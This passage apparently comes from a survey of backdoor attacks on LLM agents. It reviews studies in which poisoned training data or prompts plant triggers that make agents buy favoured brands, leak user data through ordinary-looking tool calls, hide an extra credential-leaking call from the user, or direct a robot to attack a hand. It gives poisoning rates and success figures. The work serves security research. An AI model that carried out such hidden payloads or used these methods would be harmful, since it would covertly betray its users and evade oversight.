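Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a backdoored model and that victims either use it directly or fine-tune it further. They tested ChatGLM3-6B and two models based on Llama 2, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, again with data from AgentInstruct. They planted the backdoor with AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which train a small number of parameters instead of the whole model. The active attack succeeded in 85% to 90% of triggered cases with AdaLoRA and in 95% to 100% with QLoRA. The payload never appeared in the clean tests. After further fine-tuning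 on clean data, the success rate was still 90% or higher.

These rates required a lot of poisoned data. Wang and colleagues report that 50% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, but their comparison of poisoning rates lists the same results under 100%, so the exact share is uncertain. Both figures are far higher than the 2.6% that gave Yang and colleagues a success rate of 100%. An attacker who trains the model can poison as much of the data as they like, but one who only contributes traces to somebody else's dataset could hardly supply half of it.

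At lower poisoning rates, the attack's success rate depended on the training method. For ChatGLM3-6B with AdaLoRA, success on the operating-system task fell to 70% at a poisoning rate of 60%, and to 35% at a poisoning rate of 20%. With QLoRA it stayed at 100% throughout. An attacker who can type the trigger can also try again. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 35% would give a 73% chance of at least one success in three tries, but repeated failures on the same request might not be independent.

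The test set was probably small. Every success rate on the operating-system task is a multiple of 5%, as expected with about 20 test cases, so the gap between 85% and 90% could come from a single case.

### Later replications of BadAgent

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the "you know" attack on newer but smaller Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. LoRA, the basic version of the methods in the original study, failed to plant the backdoor, so the researchers trained all the weights. The trigger then worked, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama also produced the payload on 100% of requests without the trigger, and its instruction-tuned version did so on 85%. The rate for the 1-billion-parameter Llama was 5%.

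The replication suggests that full training taught these models to execute the payload whether or not the request contains the trigger phrase. A model that downloads malware at every request has a 100% attack success rate, but its owner would quickly notice. At low poisoning rates, the Qwen models were harder to backdoor than the Llama models.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks, tests BadAgent on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, where the attack apparently succeeded in only about 10% and 13% of cases on two tasks. But the framework implements every attack as a change to one component of the agent software, so these figures may be weak evidence of how well a backdoor trained into the weights of such a model would work. By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that further scaling may make models more vulnerable to the attacks it studies.

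### A secret word for a household robot

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) backdoors the planner of a household robot. The researchers, from Binghamton University, presented the study at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. The planner, a language model on a central server, turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a set of learned numerical vectors that adapts the general model to the robot's work. The attacker tampers only with this soft prompt, so inspecting the server's model would not reveal the backdoor.

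In simplified form, the attacker looks for the soft prompt `P` that minimises

`E[L(F(P ⊕ x), y)] + E[L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y_t)]`

`F` is the unmodified language model, `x` is the request, `τ` is the trigger, and `⊕` joins pieces of input. `L` measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one. The first term keeps the plan for an ordinary request close to the correct plan, `y`, and the second pushes the plan for a triggered request towards the harmful plan, `y_t`.

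The experiments covered seven models, from GPT2-Large to Llama-3.1-8B and two small DeepSeek-R1 models, with 5,000 household activities for training and two triggers per model. Success ranged from 97.3% to 100%, but this measure gives partial credit, so it can be higher than the usual attack success rate. The harmful plan has three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two scores two thirds, even though it injures nobody. The lowest average, 97.3%, therefore means that between 91.9% and 97.3% of the plans contained all three steps, with the lower figure applying if every incomplete plan was missing just one.

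The study also shows that when the trigger is a rare string, other words can activate the backdoor. The researchers gave GPT2-Large ten triggers, some from earlier papers and the rest chosen at random. When they replaced the trigger with another word, the model produced a harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, apparently because it had learned to react to any odd word in that position. It still scored 97.1% for safe behaviour on requests with no added words, so a test using only those requests would have missed most of the problem. Triggers chosen by an optimisation procedure reduced the false trigger rate to 2.5%.

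In a household simulator, the attacked planners completed ordinary tasks about as often on average as clean ones, but success rates on individual tasks differed widely. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 97% to 62%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. The test covered only six tasks, too few to rule out that the attack harms the robot's normal work.

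Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a triggered plan on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple ended with "herical", the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved to attack the hand. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and Popular Science give the demonstration's trigger as "CF", but in the paper "cf" is an example of a hand-picked trigger from earlier work.

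Somebody has to type or say the trigger word to the robot, which limits who can use this backdoor. Planting it may be easier. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may rely on a third party instead. This planner is structurally closer to a classifier than to the shopping agent, because it writes the whole list of actions at once and reads no observations in between. The backdoor's high success rates may therefore not carry over to agents that revise their plans.

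### Backdoor, bias or paid preference?

A robot that cuts a hand when it hears "herical" clearly has a backdoor. A shopping agent that prefers one brand of sneakers is harder to classify, since it could have learned the preference from its training data, or the shop could have sold the placement to the brand. A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody planted and that depends on a condition, so the obvious criteria are concealment, intent and conditionality.

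| Case | Conditional? | Concealed? | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Adidas agent of Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A brand preference that a model learned by accident | Yes | Nobody knows of it | No |
| A sponsored preference that the shop discloses | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sponsored preference that the shop keeps quiet about | Yes | From customers only | Yes |
| The 3-billion-parameter Llama that downloads malware at every request | No | Yes | Yes |

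Conditionality helps least in telling a backdoor from a bias, because Matsuoka's formula fits any preference if one defines `T` as, for example, "the user wants sneakers". How sharply the behaviour changes is more informative. The Adidas agent with 50 poisoned traces chose the brand for every sneaker request in the test and for 0.5% of the other requests, whereas an ordinary bias towards Adidas would probably extend to shirts and boots. But an attacker can plant a broad rule, as Yang and colleagues did with their wider trigger, which would look much more like a bias. Their misfires on shoes show that even a narrow rule can affect similar requests that it was not meant to cover.

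A hidden rule that makes an agent favour one brand can be a backdoor or undisclosed advertising, depending on whether the party responsible for the agent agreed to it. Suppose a shop takes money from a sportswear brand, trains its agent to favour that brand and doesn't tell its customers. The customers get the same poor advice as they would from a backdoored agent, but the shop controls the agent and approved the rule, so this is better described as undisclosed advertising. If the company that supplied the model took the money and told neither the shop nor its customers, the same behaviour would be a backdoor.

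Intent is the hardest thing to establish from the model itself. For their translation agent, Yang and colleagues selected genuine, unaltered traces so that the favoured tool appeared as often as they wanted, in up to all 80 translation examples. A careless curator could assemble the same dataset by accident, and training on it would produce the same agent. Yang and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the method, personalising an agent to its user's wishes.

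Matsuoka's scale for evidence about attacks accounts for this uncertainty. One level covers real systems or released models that behave in a security-relevant way without proof of malice, and a higher level covers confirmed malicious models or real compromises. Most suspicious brand preferences would probably stay at the lower level until somebody found the poisoned traces or the contract behind them.

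A tester can at least establish whether a preference exists, for example by swapping the brand names on otherwise identical product listings and seeing whether the agent's choice follows the name. If it does, that is enough reason to correct the agent, whatever the cause. But the shop still won't know whether its supplier was careless or dishonest, which matters if it is about to download the supplier's next model.

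## Triggers in web pages, tool outputs and other observations

An observation trigger appears in something the environment returns to the agent, such as a web page, a tool's output, a screenshot or a camera image. The user can make an ordinary request and still set off the backdoor if the agent encounters the trigger while it works.

### A normal search, then a biased choice

The user asks for black sneakers, and the backdoored agent searches for them as any other agent would. The shop returns results from several brands. If they include an Adidas pair, the agent buys it without properly considering the others. Otherwise, it compares price, colour and size as usual.

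The payload can't begin in the first step because the agent hasn't seen any results yet. Someone who checked only the request and the first search would find nothing unusual.

Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker needs no access to the user or the agent. The shop already sells Adidas sneakers and shows them to anyone who searches, so the trigger is already in the environment. If the trigger wouldn't otherwise appear, the attacker has to put it where agents will read it, for example by publishing a web page or listing a product. That is still easier than getting a message into a stranger's shopping agent.

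In return, the attacker gives up some control. The formula for the expected number of payloads, `A = n × r × s`, still applies, but `r` is now the share of requests that lead the agent to an observation containing the trigger. In the imaginary shop with 200 sneaker requests a day, suppose half the searches return an Adidas pair. A perfectly reliable backdoor then biases 100 choices a day instead of 200. That number changes whenever the shop changes its stock or its ranking.

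### How well the shopping agent learned the trigger

For their Observation-Attack, Yang and colleagues used the same Llama 2 model and training set as for the query trigger. They again had GPT-4 write the poisoned traces, but this time told it to search normally and prioritize any Adidas products in the results.

| Poisoned traces | Attack success rate | Shopping reward on sneaker requests | Sneaker requests completed |
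|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 64.5 | 86% |
| 0, plus 50 harmless traces | 7% | 54.8 | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 45.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 48% | 49.8 | 94% |
| 20 | 49% | 48.4 | 92% |
| 30 | 50% | 44.9 | 91% |
| 40 | 78% | 38.6 | 89% |
| 50 | 78% | 40.0 | 89% |

Five poisoned traces only raised the success rate from 9% to 17%, a difference of eight cases in 100 test requests, which could be partly chance. With the query trigger, the same number of traces gave a rate of 37%. The rate stayed near 50% between 10 and 30 traces, then jumped to 78% at the top of the range. The plateau has no obvious cause, so it may just reflect differences between training runs. Since a clean agent picks the brand in 7% to 9% of cases anyway, the backdoor accounts for roughly 70 of the 78 successes.

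Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent has more trouble noticing and reacting to a trigger when it is in an observation than when it is in the request, but they don't test why. The clean training data may be part of the reason, if they include searches that returned Adidas products and ended with the agent buying something else. The payloads also differ, since an agent with the query trigger adds "Adidas" to its search and then sees mostly Adidas products, whereas an agent with the observation trigger has to pick the right pair out of a mixed list.

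The observation trigger disturbed other tasks less. The researchers' explanation is that the agent never has to learn a malicious first thought, so it still starts other tasks in the right direction. With 50 poisoned traces, the poisoned agent's reward on shopping requests without sneakers was 65.1, compared with 62.3 for an agent given harmless traces. Its knowledge-graph score was also slightly higher, and its scores on the other four tasks were within a percentage point of the other agent's.

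This advantage mostly disappeared when Yang and colleagues added general chat data to the training set. The reward on shopping requests without sneakers was then 43.6, about as low as with the query trigger and almost ten points below a clean agent's. Across the other five tasks, the observation trigger did better than the query trigger on three and worse on two. The added data also lowered the observation trigger's success rate from 78% to 64%, while the query trigger still worked 99% of the time.

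The 78% covers only requests for which a normal search returns Adidas sneakers. Yang and colleagues excluded all others because the attack can't succeed on them. They also report choosing requests for which clean models would not pick Adidas, which is hard to reconcile with the clean agent's 9% unless the agent's choices vary from run to run.

Because of the filtering, the two triggers were also tested on partly different requests. The comparison covers only one brand, one simulated shop and one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. When the researchers widened both triggers to other goods that Adidas sells, the observation trigger succeeded 61% of the time and the query trigger 68%, so the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 7.

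### Hidden buttons and bait products

*BadAgent*, the study with the "you know" trigger, also includes what Wang and colleagues call passive attacks, in which the attacker changes the agent's environment instead of typing to the agent. In the web-navigation attack, the trigger is an invisible button in a page's code, and the agent clicks it. The button could lead to a phishing attack or run code that mines cryptocurrency. Even a button that does nothing could trap the agent in a loop of clicking. In the shopping attack, the attacker lists a particular product, and the agent buys it as soon as it appears.

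The shopping attack succeeded in 94% to 100% of triggered cases and the navigation attack in 91% to 100%, across three models and two training methods. The payload never appeared without the trigger, and models without the backdoor never produced it. Further training on clean data left the shopping attack's average success at 94%.

These results conflict with the idea that observation triggers are harder to learn. At the lowest poisoning rate, 20%, and with the weaker training method, AdaLoRA, the shopping trigger worked 86% of the time and the navigation trigger 91%, compared with 35% for "you know". One likely reason is that the trigger and the target are the same object, so the agent only has to learn to click the button or buy the product whenever it appears. Ordinary training data wouldn't contain either object, so there are no clean examples of the agent ignoring them.

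The test sets were small, though. The shopping success rates are all consistent with about 36 cases, and the clean scores for web navigation are all multiples of 1/13, which is consistent with 13 cases.

### A notice in a customer's record

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested triggers that don't look like a target. In one experiment, a customer-service agent uses tools to handle retail orders. When a tool returns a customer's record containing a certain harmless-looking notice, the backdoored agent sends the customer's data to an outside server and then completes the order.

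In a second experiment, an agent navigates simulated websites. The trigger is a page element that is invisible to people but appears in the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that the agent reads. The payload sends the user's goal to an outside server.

Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies training traces. Such an attacker can edit the recorded observations as well as the agent's actions, so the training data can contain a trigger that no real environment has returned. The backdoor stays dormant until someone puts the trigger into a web page or a tool's output.

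The attack on the customer-service agent had a sharp threshold between 80 and 100 poisoned samples. The agent never leaked data after training on 40 poisoned samples, but it leaked data in 1% of tasks after 80 and in 97% after 100 (2.5% of the training data). The attack on the web agent needed at least 225 poisoned samples to have any effect and succeeded 99% of the time with 454 (1% of the training data). With 5% of the data poisoned, the customer-service attack succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and almost 100% of the time on three larger Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

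With 5% of the data poisoned, a 100-token trigger in natural language worked 98% of the time, but one made of random-looking identifiers worked only 8% of the time. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the model needs more examples to learn a string without natural language patterns.

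The three studies suggest that placing a trigger in an observation doesn't by itself make it hard to learn. Agents learned the natural-language notice and the invisible button easily, although each sat inside a longer observation. The brand name was harder to learn. Unlike the other two, it is common in ordinary shopping data and requires the agent to choose among similar products.

The payload also affects how easy the attack is to notice. Agents trained to leak data were about as successful at their tasks as clean ones. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained the web agent to go to an attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

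### Phone notifications and misdirected clicks

Many newer agents operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots, so an observation trigger can be a picture. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the app icons in phone notifications as triggers. The attacker publishes a backdoored model, waits for somebody to run a phone agent on it, and sends that person an ordinary message or friend request. The notification shows the app's icon, the agent captures it in a screenshot, and the model carries out the action tied to that icon. Leaked phone numbers and email addresses are enough to reach a chosen victim.

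Different icons trigger different actions, so a series of notifications from TikTok, Discord and WeChat can make the agent click, type and return to the home screen in turn. In one scenario, a notification sends the agent to a phishing site. In another, the agent stops early and reports that it has finished. The attack is more active than those on shopping agents because the attacker decides when to send each trigger, but it requires no access to the phone.

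The icons were hard to learn because they were small and looked alike. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the model in two phases, first to represent screenshots differently depending on the icon they contained, then to match each icon to its action. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across ten phone operations, with about 2,000 training samples per icon.

Timing and false triggers could still limit the attack. The agents take a screenshot every two to three seconds and a notification lasts two to five seconds, so an agent would sometimes miss a short notification that falls between screenshots. The trigger is also the icon rather than the message, so a real Discord message would presumably set off the same action. On a busy phone that might happen many times a day, and the owner would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

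*VisualTrap* (2025) attacks visual grounding, the later stage in which the agent turns a plan such as "click the search button" into a position on the screen. When the trigger is on the screen, the agent clicks on the trigger even though its written plan is correct, so reading the agent's reasoning would not reveal the attack.

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes ScreenHijack, an attack on phone agents that is triggered by an imperceptible change to the screenshot. Such a change won't appear by accident, as a Discord icon might, but the attacker needs a way to alter the agent's screenshots.

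### A knife on the kitchen counter

In a household robot, the trigger can be an object in the room. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to control robots in simulated homes. In one simulator, the trigger was a knife in view and the payload was to put the knife on the sofa. In the other, the payload was to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Unlike the household robot in the earlier experiment, these robots didn't need anyone to give them a secret word.

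Zhan and colleagues define the trigger step, `t̂`, as the first step at which the object is visible. The robot follows

`π_benign` if `t < t̂`, and `π_attack` if `t ≥ t̂`

where `π_benign` and `π_attack` are its normal and malicious ways of choosing actions. The payload is a plan of several steps, and successful attacks took nine steps on average. The model sees only the current camera image, so once the knife is out of view it presumably has to rely on the text record of earlier steps to continue the plan.

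The payload can't begin in step 1 if the agent starts with only a written request, but it could if the agent starts with a camera image or screenshot. The robot, for example, receives an image before it acts, so a knife in that image could affect its first action.

False triggers were a serious problem because an object looks different from every angle. After ordinary training on a mixture of normal and malicious trajectories, the model InternVL3-8B started the malicious plan in 81% of the vase simulator's test scenes that had no vase. Zhan and colleagues then added a second stage of training on pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger object, teaching the model to prefer the malicious action only when the object was present. This reduced the false trigger rate to 0% in both simulators and raised the attack success rate in the vase simulator from 69% to 81%.

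The attack carried over to 27 tasks with knives in unlikely settings such as bathrooms and gardens, where the models started the malicious plan 92% of the time. The fully trained attack models completed only 18% to 34% of ordinary tasks, though this was still slightly more than models trained on clean data alone. The payload was a single task that the models had practised many times, so its high success rate is weak evidence that an attacker could teach a robot a more varied plan.

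### Web pages that poison training data

In all these attacks, the attacker trains the model or supplies its training data. Boisvert and colleagues also tested what they call environment poisoning, an attack that begins with a web page or tool the attacker controls. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, likewise lists data collection among the stages where malicious behaviour can enter a model.

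Developers often train a small agent, the student, on trajectories recorded from a stronger one, the teacher. The attack exploits this in four steps:

1. The attacker adds a trigger `t` and hidden instructions `j` to a page or tool output with normal content `o`, so that the teacher reads `(o, t, j)`.
2. The teacher follows the instructions and performs the malicious action.
3. The developer's software records the trajectory and adds it to the training data.
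4. The student learns to perform the malicious action when it reads similar content.

In the web experiment, language models assigned a goal to each recorded trajectory and kept only the trajectories that made sense for that goal. Even after this filtering, 1,242 poisoned samples remained, 2.3% of a training set of about 54,000. In the customer-service experiment, a tool that appeared to log compliance data carried the instructions, and 200 of 4,000 samples were poisoned.

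After training, the customer-service agent leaked data in 100% of triggered tasks and the web agent in 92%. Both also got better at their ordinary tasks, as expected after training on a strong teacher's work. A developer who measured only task success would therefore have seen only an improvement.

The attacker doesn't need access to the dataset, but the teacher must visit the page while it collects data, and the student must later read the same trigger. An attacker who controls many websites, or one widely used tool, has the best chance of meeting both conditions. The recorded trajectories still contain the hidden instructions, so a developer can screen the data for them before training.

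### Backdoor or indirect prompt injection?

Xu and Parhi class backdoors as attacks on training and prompt injection as an attack at inference, when the model is in use. Environment poisoning falls into both classes because it attacks the teacher at inference with an indirect prompt injection and then alters the student through training.

The clearest test of whether a single agent is responding to a backdoor trigger or an indirect prompt injection is to show the same observation to an unaltered copy of its model. An injection works on the copy too, whereas a backdoor's trigger affects only the altered model.

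| What the agent reads | Does it contain instructions? | Payload from the unaltered model | Payload from the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Adidas pair in the search results | No | 9% | 78% |
| A product planted in the shop | No | 0% | 94–100% |
| An invisible button | No | 0% | 91–100% |
| Injected text in a tool's output | Yes | 17% | 100% |
| Injected text in a web page | Yes | 41% | 92% |

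The first three cases are backdoors, but the last two, from the environment-poisoning experiments, mix a backdoor with prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues used the injected text as the trigger when they tested the student, and they acknowledge that this might simply be prompt injection. They answer that the same text worked only 17% and 41% of the time on the student before training.

The researchers compared the poisoned student with the same model before any training, when the web agent could complete less than 1% of its tasks. Learning to use tools and web pages might itself have made the agent better at carrying out injected instructions. The comparison did not include a student trained on the same amount of clean data, which would show how much of the increase came from the poison.

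Two further experiments would help classify the result. If the student still leaked data when it read the trigger `t` without the instructions `j`, it would have a backdoor in the strict sense. If instead it followed injected instructions of any kind more often than before, it would have a general weakness rather than a hidden rule with a specific trigger. Boisvert and colleagues claim that environment poisoning implants persistent backdoors activated by a trigger, but they also conclude from the comparison with the untrained student that it makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection. The second claim fits their evidence better, because they tested the student with the full injected text, not a harmless trigger alone.

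Physical triggers are easier to classify because an object such as a knife can't contain an instruction. The trigger in *StepTrigger* (2026) can't contain one either. It is a legged robot's contact state, presumably which feet are touching the ground.

A phone notification can carry an injected instruction, a backdoor trigger, or both. Suppose a Discord message tells the agent to open a link, and the agent does so. It may have followed the text, as an unaltered agent might, or reacted to the icon because it has the notification backdoor. A tester could send the same text through another app, then an empty message through Discord, and see which makes the agent act.

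Checking an observation for instructions is not enough to tell whether an agent has a backdoor. A flattering product description might persuade an unaltered shopping agent to buy a worse pair of sneakers without giving it any instructions. This is manipulation, but not a backdoor or an injected instruction. Comparing the agent with an unaltered copy avoids this confusion, although somebody who downloaded a finished agent may not have a clean copy.

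Injected instructions and backdoors require different repairs. Removing injected instructions from a page stops that injection for every agent that reads the page. Removing a backdoor's trigger from one page helps little if the trigger is a common brand or a kitchen knife, so the owner has to repair or replace the model. In the mixed cases, the owner needs to remove the injected text as well as fix or replace the model, since even the original models followed that text 17% and 41% of the time.

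## Reasoning steps as trigger, carrier and target

The reasoning an agent writes can play three roles in a backdoor. It is the target if the attacker wants to change the intermediate steps, whether or not the final answer also changes. It is a carrier if it connects a trigger outside the reasoning to the payload, and it is the trigger if something the model writes while reasoning activates the backdoor.

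The name "thought attack" could refer to any of these roles, but they put the trigger in different places:

| Role of the reasoning | Example | Where the trigger is |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A translation agent that always calls one tool | The request |
| Carrier | BadChain and the Plan-of-Thought backdoor | The request |
| Trigger | DarkMind | The model's own reasoning |

### A correct translation from the attacker's tool

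The attack on the translation agent is what Yang and colleagues call Thought-Attack. Its poisoned trajectories have the form

`(q, ta'_1, ..., ta'_{N-1}, ta_N)`

The request `q` and the final answer `ta_N` are normal. In practice the attacker may leave some of the intermediate steps alone.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 4,000 traces from ToolBench, a much larger collection of tasks that require tools. Eighty of the traces were translation tasks, which three tools could perform. Across versions of the training set, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these 80 traces used the attacker's preferred tool, and the other two tools split the rest equally. Each trained agent received 100 translation requests and 100 other requests. The researchers counted how often each agent used only the preferred tool and how often it used that tool at all.

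Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned agents became more likely to call the preferred tool and completed about as many tasks as the clean agent. However, the clean agent's training data contained no examples of that tool. When 25% of the training traces were poisoned, the preferred tool appeared in 20 traces and each of the other two in 30, so it was still the least common. Any increase at that level might only mean that the agent had learned the tool existed. An agent trained on equal numbers of traces for each tool would have been a better baseline.

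The formula for Thought-Attack has no altered request, but the backdoor still activates only when the user asks for a translation. This trigger is a topic in the request, like "sneakers" for the shopping agent. Yang and colleagues first divide attacks by whether they change the final answer, then divide only those that do by trigger location. Thought-Attack leaves the answer unchanged, so it is defined by where the harm appears.

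An observation trigger can also leave the answer unchanged. The customer-service agent that leaks data after reading a notice in a customer's record still completes the order. It has the same kind of outcome as the translation agent, although its trigger is in a tool's output.

Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues with "thought-level triggers". *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026), which studies backdoors that appear only after a model is compressed, uses the term "reasoning-stage triggers". A reader who took these descriptions literally might search the translation agent's thoughts for a trigger and miss the one in the request.

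The harm in Thought-Attack also comes more from an action than from a thought, because a plan to use an untrusted tool exposes nothing until the agent calls that tool.

### Data that leaves through ordinary tool calls

An untrusted translation tool sees the text that the user wants translated. An agent with a memory can give away far more and still answer the question. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, demonstrate this with an attack called Back-Reveal. The attacker publishes a model that supposedly specialises in one field, such as livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, or AI coursework. When a request contains certain words, the agent does the following:

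1. It calls its memory tool and retrieves what it has stored about the user.
2. It makes what looks like a search request, with the user's data inside.
3. The attacker's server, which poses as a documentation service, keeps the data and returns relevant information.
4. The agent uses that information to answer the user.

The agent is supposed to use both tools, so neither call is suspicious by its type alone. The trigger is a combination of one to five words from the chosen field, in any order, such as the names of a streaming program and a streaming site. People who download a livestreaming assistant will use such words often, so `r`, the share of requests that set off the backdoor in the formula `A = n × r × s`, is much higher than in a general assistant.

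Zhang and Pei trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. Across the models, fields and trigger lengths, the agent made both calls in the right order for 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered requests. On 5,000 general requests, the false trigger rate was about 1% for single-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. General requests rarely concern livestreaming, though, so the 0.3% rate is weak evidence of how often a livestreamer would activate a three-word trigger by using two of its words.

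The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by less than 1%. The test used ordinary requests, so it didn't measure the quality of the answers that accompany a leak.

The attacker's server can also shape its replies so that the agent leads the user to reveal more. Zhang and Pei estimate that a fully cooperative user would lose about 7.8 of ten pieces of personal information in five turns. The estimate falls to 0.8 if there is only a 25% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists. They calculated both numbers from the success rates of separate stages and describe the higher one as an upper bound.

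The server can keep the backdoor active by putting trigger words into the documents it returns. The agent then repeats those words in its own replies, where they can set off the backdoor again even if the user has stopped using them. An attack that began with a query trigger can continue through observations and the model's own text. The estimate of 7.8 assumes that the trigger persists in this way.

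*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack of this type, SilentCall. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, the agent makes the legitimate tool call and adds another that leaks credentials. It did this for at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned the extra call in its visible response. The paper also shows that monitoring tool calls can catch the attack, so the operator may have a record of the leak even when the user sees only a correct answer.

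### A planted step between the trigger and the answer

Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, used reasoning as a carrier. Their attack exploits chain-of-thought prompting, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning in the same way. A normal example consists of a question, reasoning steps and an answer:

`[q_k, x_1, ..., x_M, a_k]`

The attacker alters some of the examples:

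`[q_k + t, x_1, ..., x_M, x*, a*_k]`

Here `t` is the trigger, `x*` an extra reasoning step and `a*_k` the wrong answer that follows from it. When the trigger also appears in the user's question, the model tends to copy the pattern. For example, it solves an arithmetic problem normally, then multiplies the result by 2.1.

The attacker needs to alter the prompt, but doesn't need to train the model or see its weights. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the user's messages could do this. The rule exists only in the prompt, so the same model doesn't follow it when given clean examples.

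They tested four models from 2022 and 2023 on six sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The attack's average success rate was 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. No model resisted the attack overall. Llama 2 came closest on a task of joining the last letters of words, where the attack succeeded in 36% to 40% of cases.

These rates measure how often the planted step takes effect, and the model can still miss the attacker's intended answer when it does. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the attack on Llama 2 had a success rate of 82% to 89%, but the model reached the attacker's exact answer only 5% to 7% of the time. That answer was the correct one multiplied by 2.1, and Llama 2 solved only about a third of these problems even without an attack. The low rate of exact answers may matter only to an attacker who needs a specific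 number rather than any wrong answer.

The planted step seems essential. When the altered examples contained the trigger and the wrong answer but no extra step, the attack's success rate never exceeded 18.3%. When Xiang and colleagues shuffled the reasoning steps within the examples, the success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 97.0% to 37.7%. Shuffling all the words in those steps reduced it to 0.4%. Neither change is a good defense, because the model also learns from the order of normal steps. With clean examples, shuffling the steps reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%, and shuffling the words reduced it to 53.5%.

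In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase. When the examples included the planted step, it generally described the phrase as a signal to change the result. Without the step, it attributed no significant role to the phrase. This agrees with the other results but is weaker evidence, since a model's explanation of its behaviour may not match the actual cause.

BadChain can fail if its set-up changes slightly. On GSM8K, moving the trigger from the end of the user's question to the middle reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97% to 6%, although the position hardly mattered for the symbolic task. When Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tested BadChain for comparison in *DarkMind*, it succeeded only about 10% of the time on arithmetic and commonsense problems. They gave the model just one altered example and suggest that this explains the difference.

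The Plan-of-Thought backdoor applies a similar idea to agents with tools. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) hide instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that defines an agent's role and that users normally don't see. When the trigger appears in the user's request, these instructions affect the agent's plan, leading it to call the attacker's tool. The attack needs no training. The attacker, who could be a prompt engineer hired by the agent's owner, must also be able to add a tool to the agent's toolkit.

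The benchmark covers 13 language models and ten scenarios, including finance and autonomous driving. It compares the Plan-of-Thought backdoor with other attacks, such as prompt injection and memory poisoning. Its headline success rate of 84.30% is the highest average among all these attacks, so it shouldn't be read as the success rate of the Plan-of-Thought backdoor.

### An addition sign as the trigger

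In DarkMind, the trigger is a pattern in the model's reasoning. The attacker builds a customised chatbot, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, and hides the backdoor rule among its instructions. The attack doesn't require changing the user's request or the model's weights.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. An instant trigger changes the calculation as soon as it appears, for example by making the model subtract whenever a step calls for addition. With a retrospective trigger, the model first finishes a normal solution, then checks it for a pattern and adds malicious steps if the pattern is present. The pattern can be an arithmetic operator, a common word or a single letter. In the coordinates introduced earlier, both kinds usually have `p = s`, because the trigger and the payload appear in the same reply.

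They tested five models on eight sets of problems. The table gives the success rates for three of the sets, once the trigger had activated:

| Model | Wrong answers on GSM8K without an attack | Operator trigger, GSM8K | Word trigger, StrategyQA | Letter trigger, last-letter task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.5% | 74.5% | 35.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 34.7% | 72.0% | 47.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 94.4% |
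| GPT-4o | 6.1% | 94.5% | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 0% | 100% | 75.4% | 99.3% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were the most resistant, apparently because they reasoned too poorly to carry out the attacker's instructions. BadChain also had its highest success rate on the most capable model tested. A company that switches its chatbot to a better model may therefore make this kind of attack more reliable.

Guo and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success for operator triggers, which makes some results for weaker models hard to interpret. Llama 3 got 78% of MATH problems wrong without an attack, yet the operator trigger's "success rate" was only 50%. The o1 result on GSM8K is much more convincing because the model made no mistakes there until the trigger activated.

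A separate score measures whether the trigger activates when it should. It is an F1 score:

`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

`P` is the share of activations that occurred in triggered cases, and `R` is the share of triggered cases in which the backdoor activated. A low score can therefore mean missed triggers, false triggers or both. The average score across models was between 89.6% and 92.1% on each of the five arithmetic sets. For GPT-4o with a word trigger, removing the retrospective check lowered the score from 86% to 67%, mainly because false triggers rose from 13 to 44.

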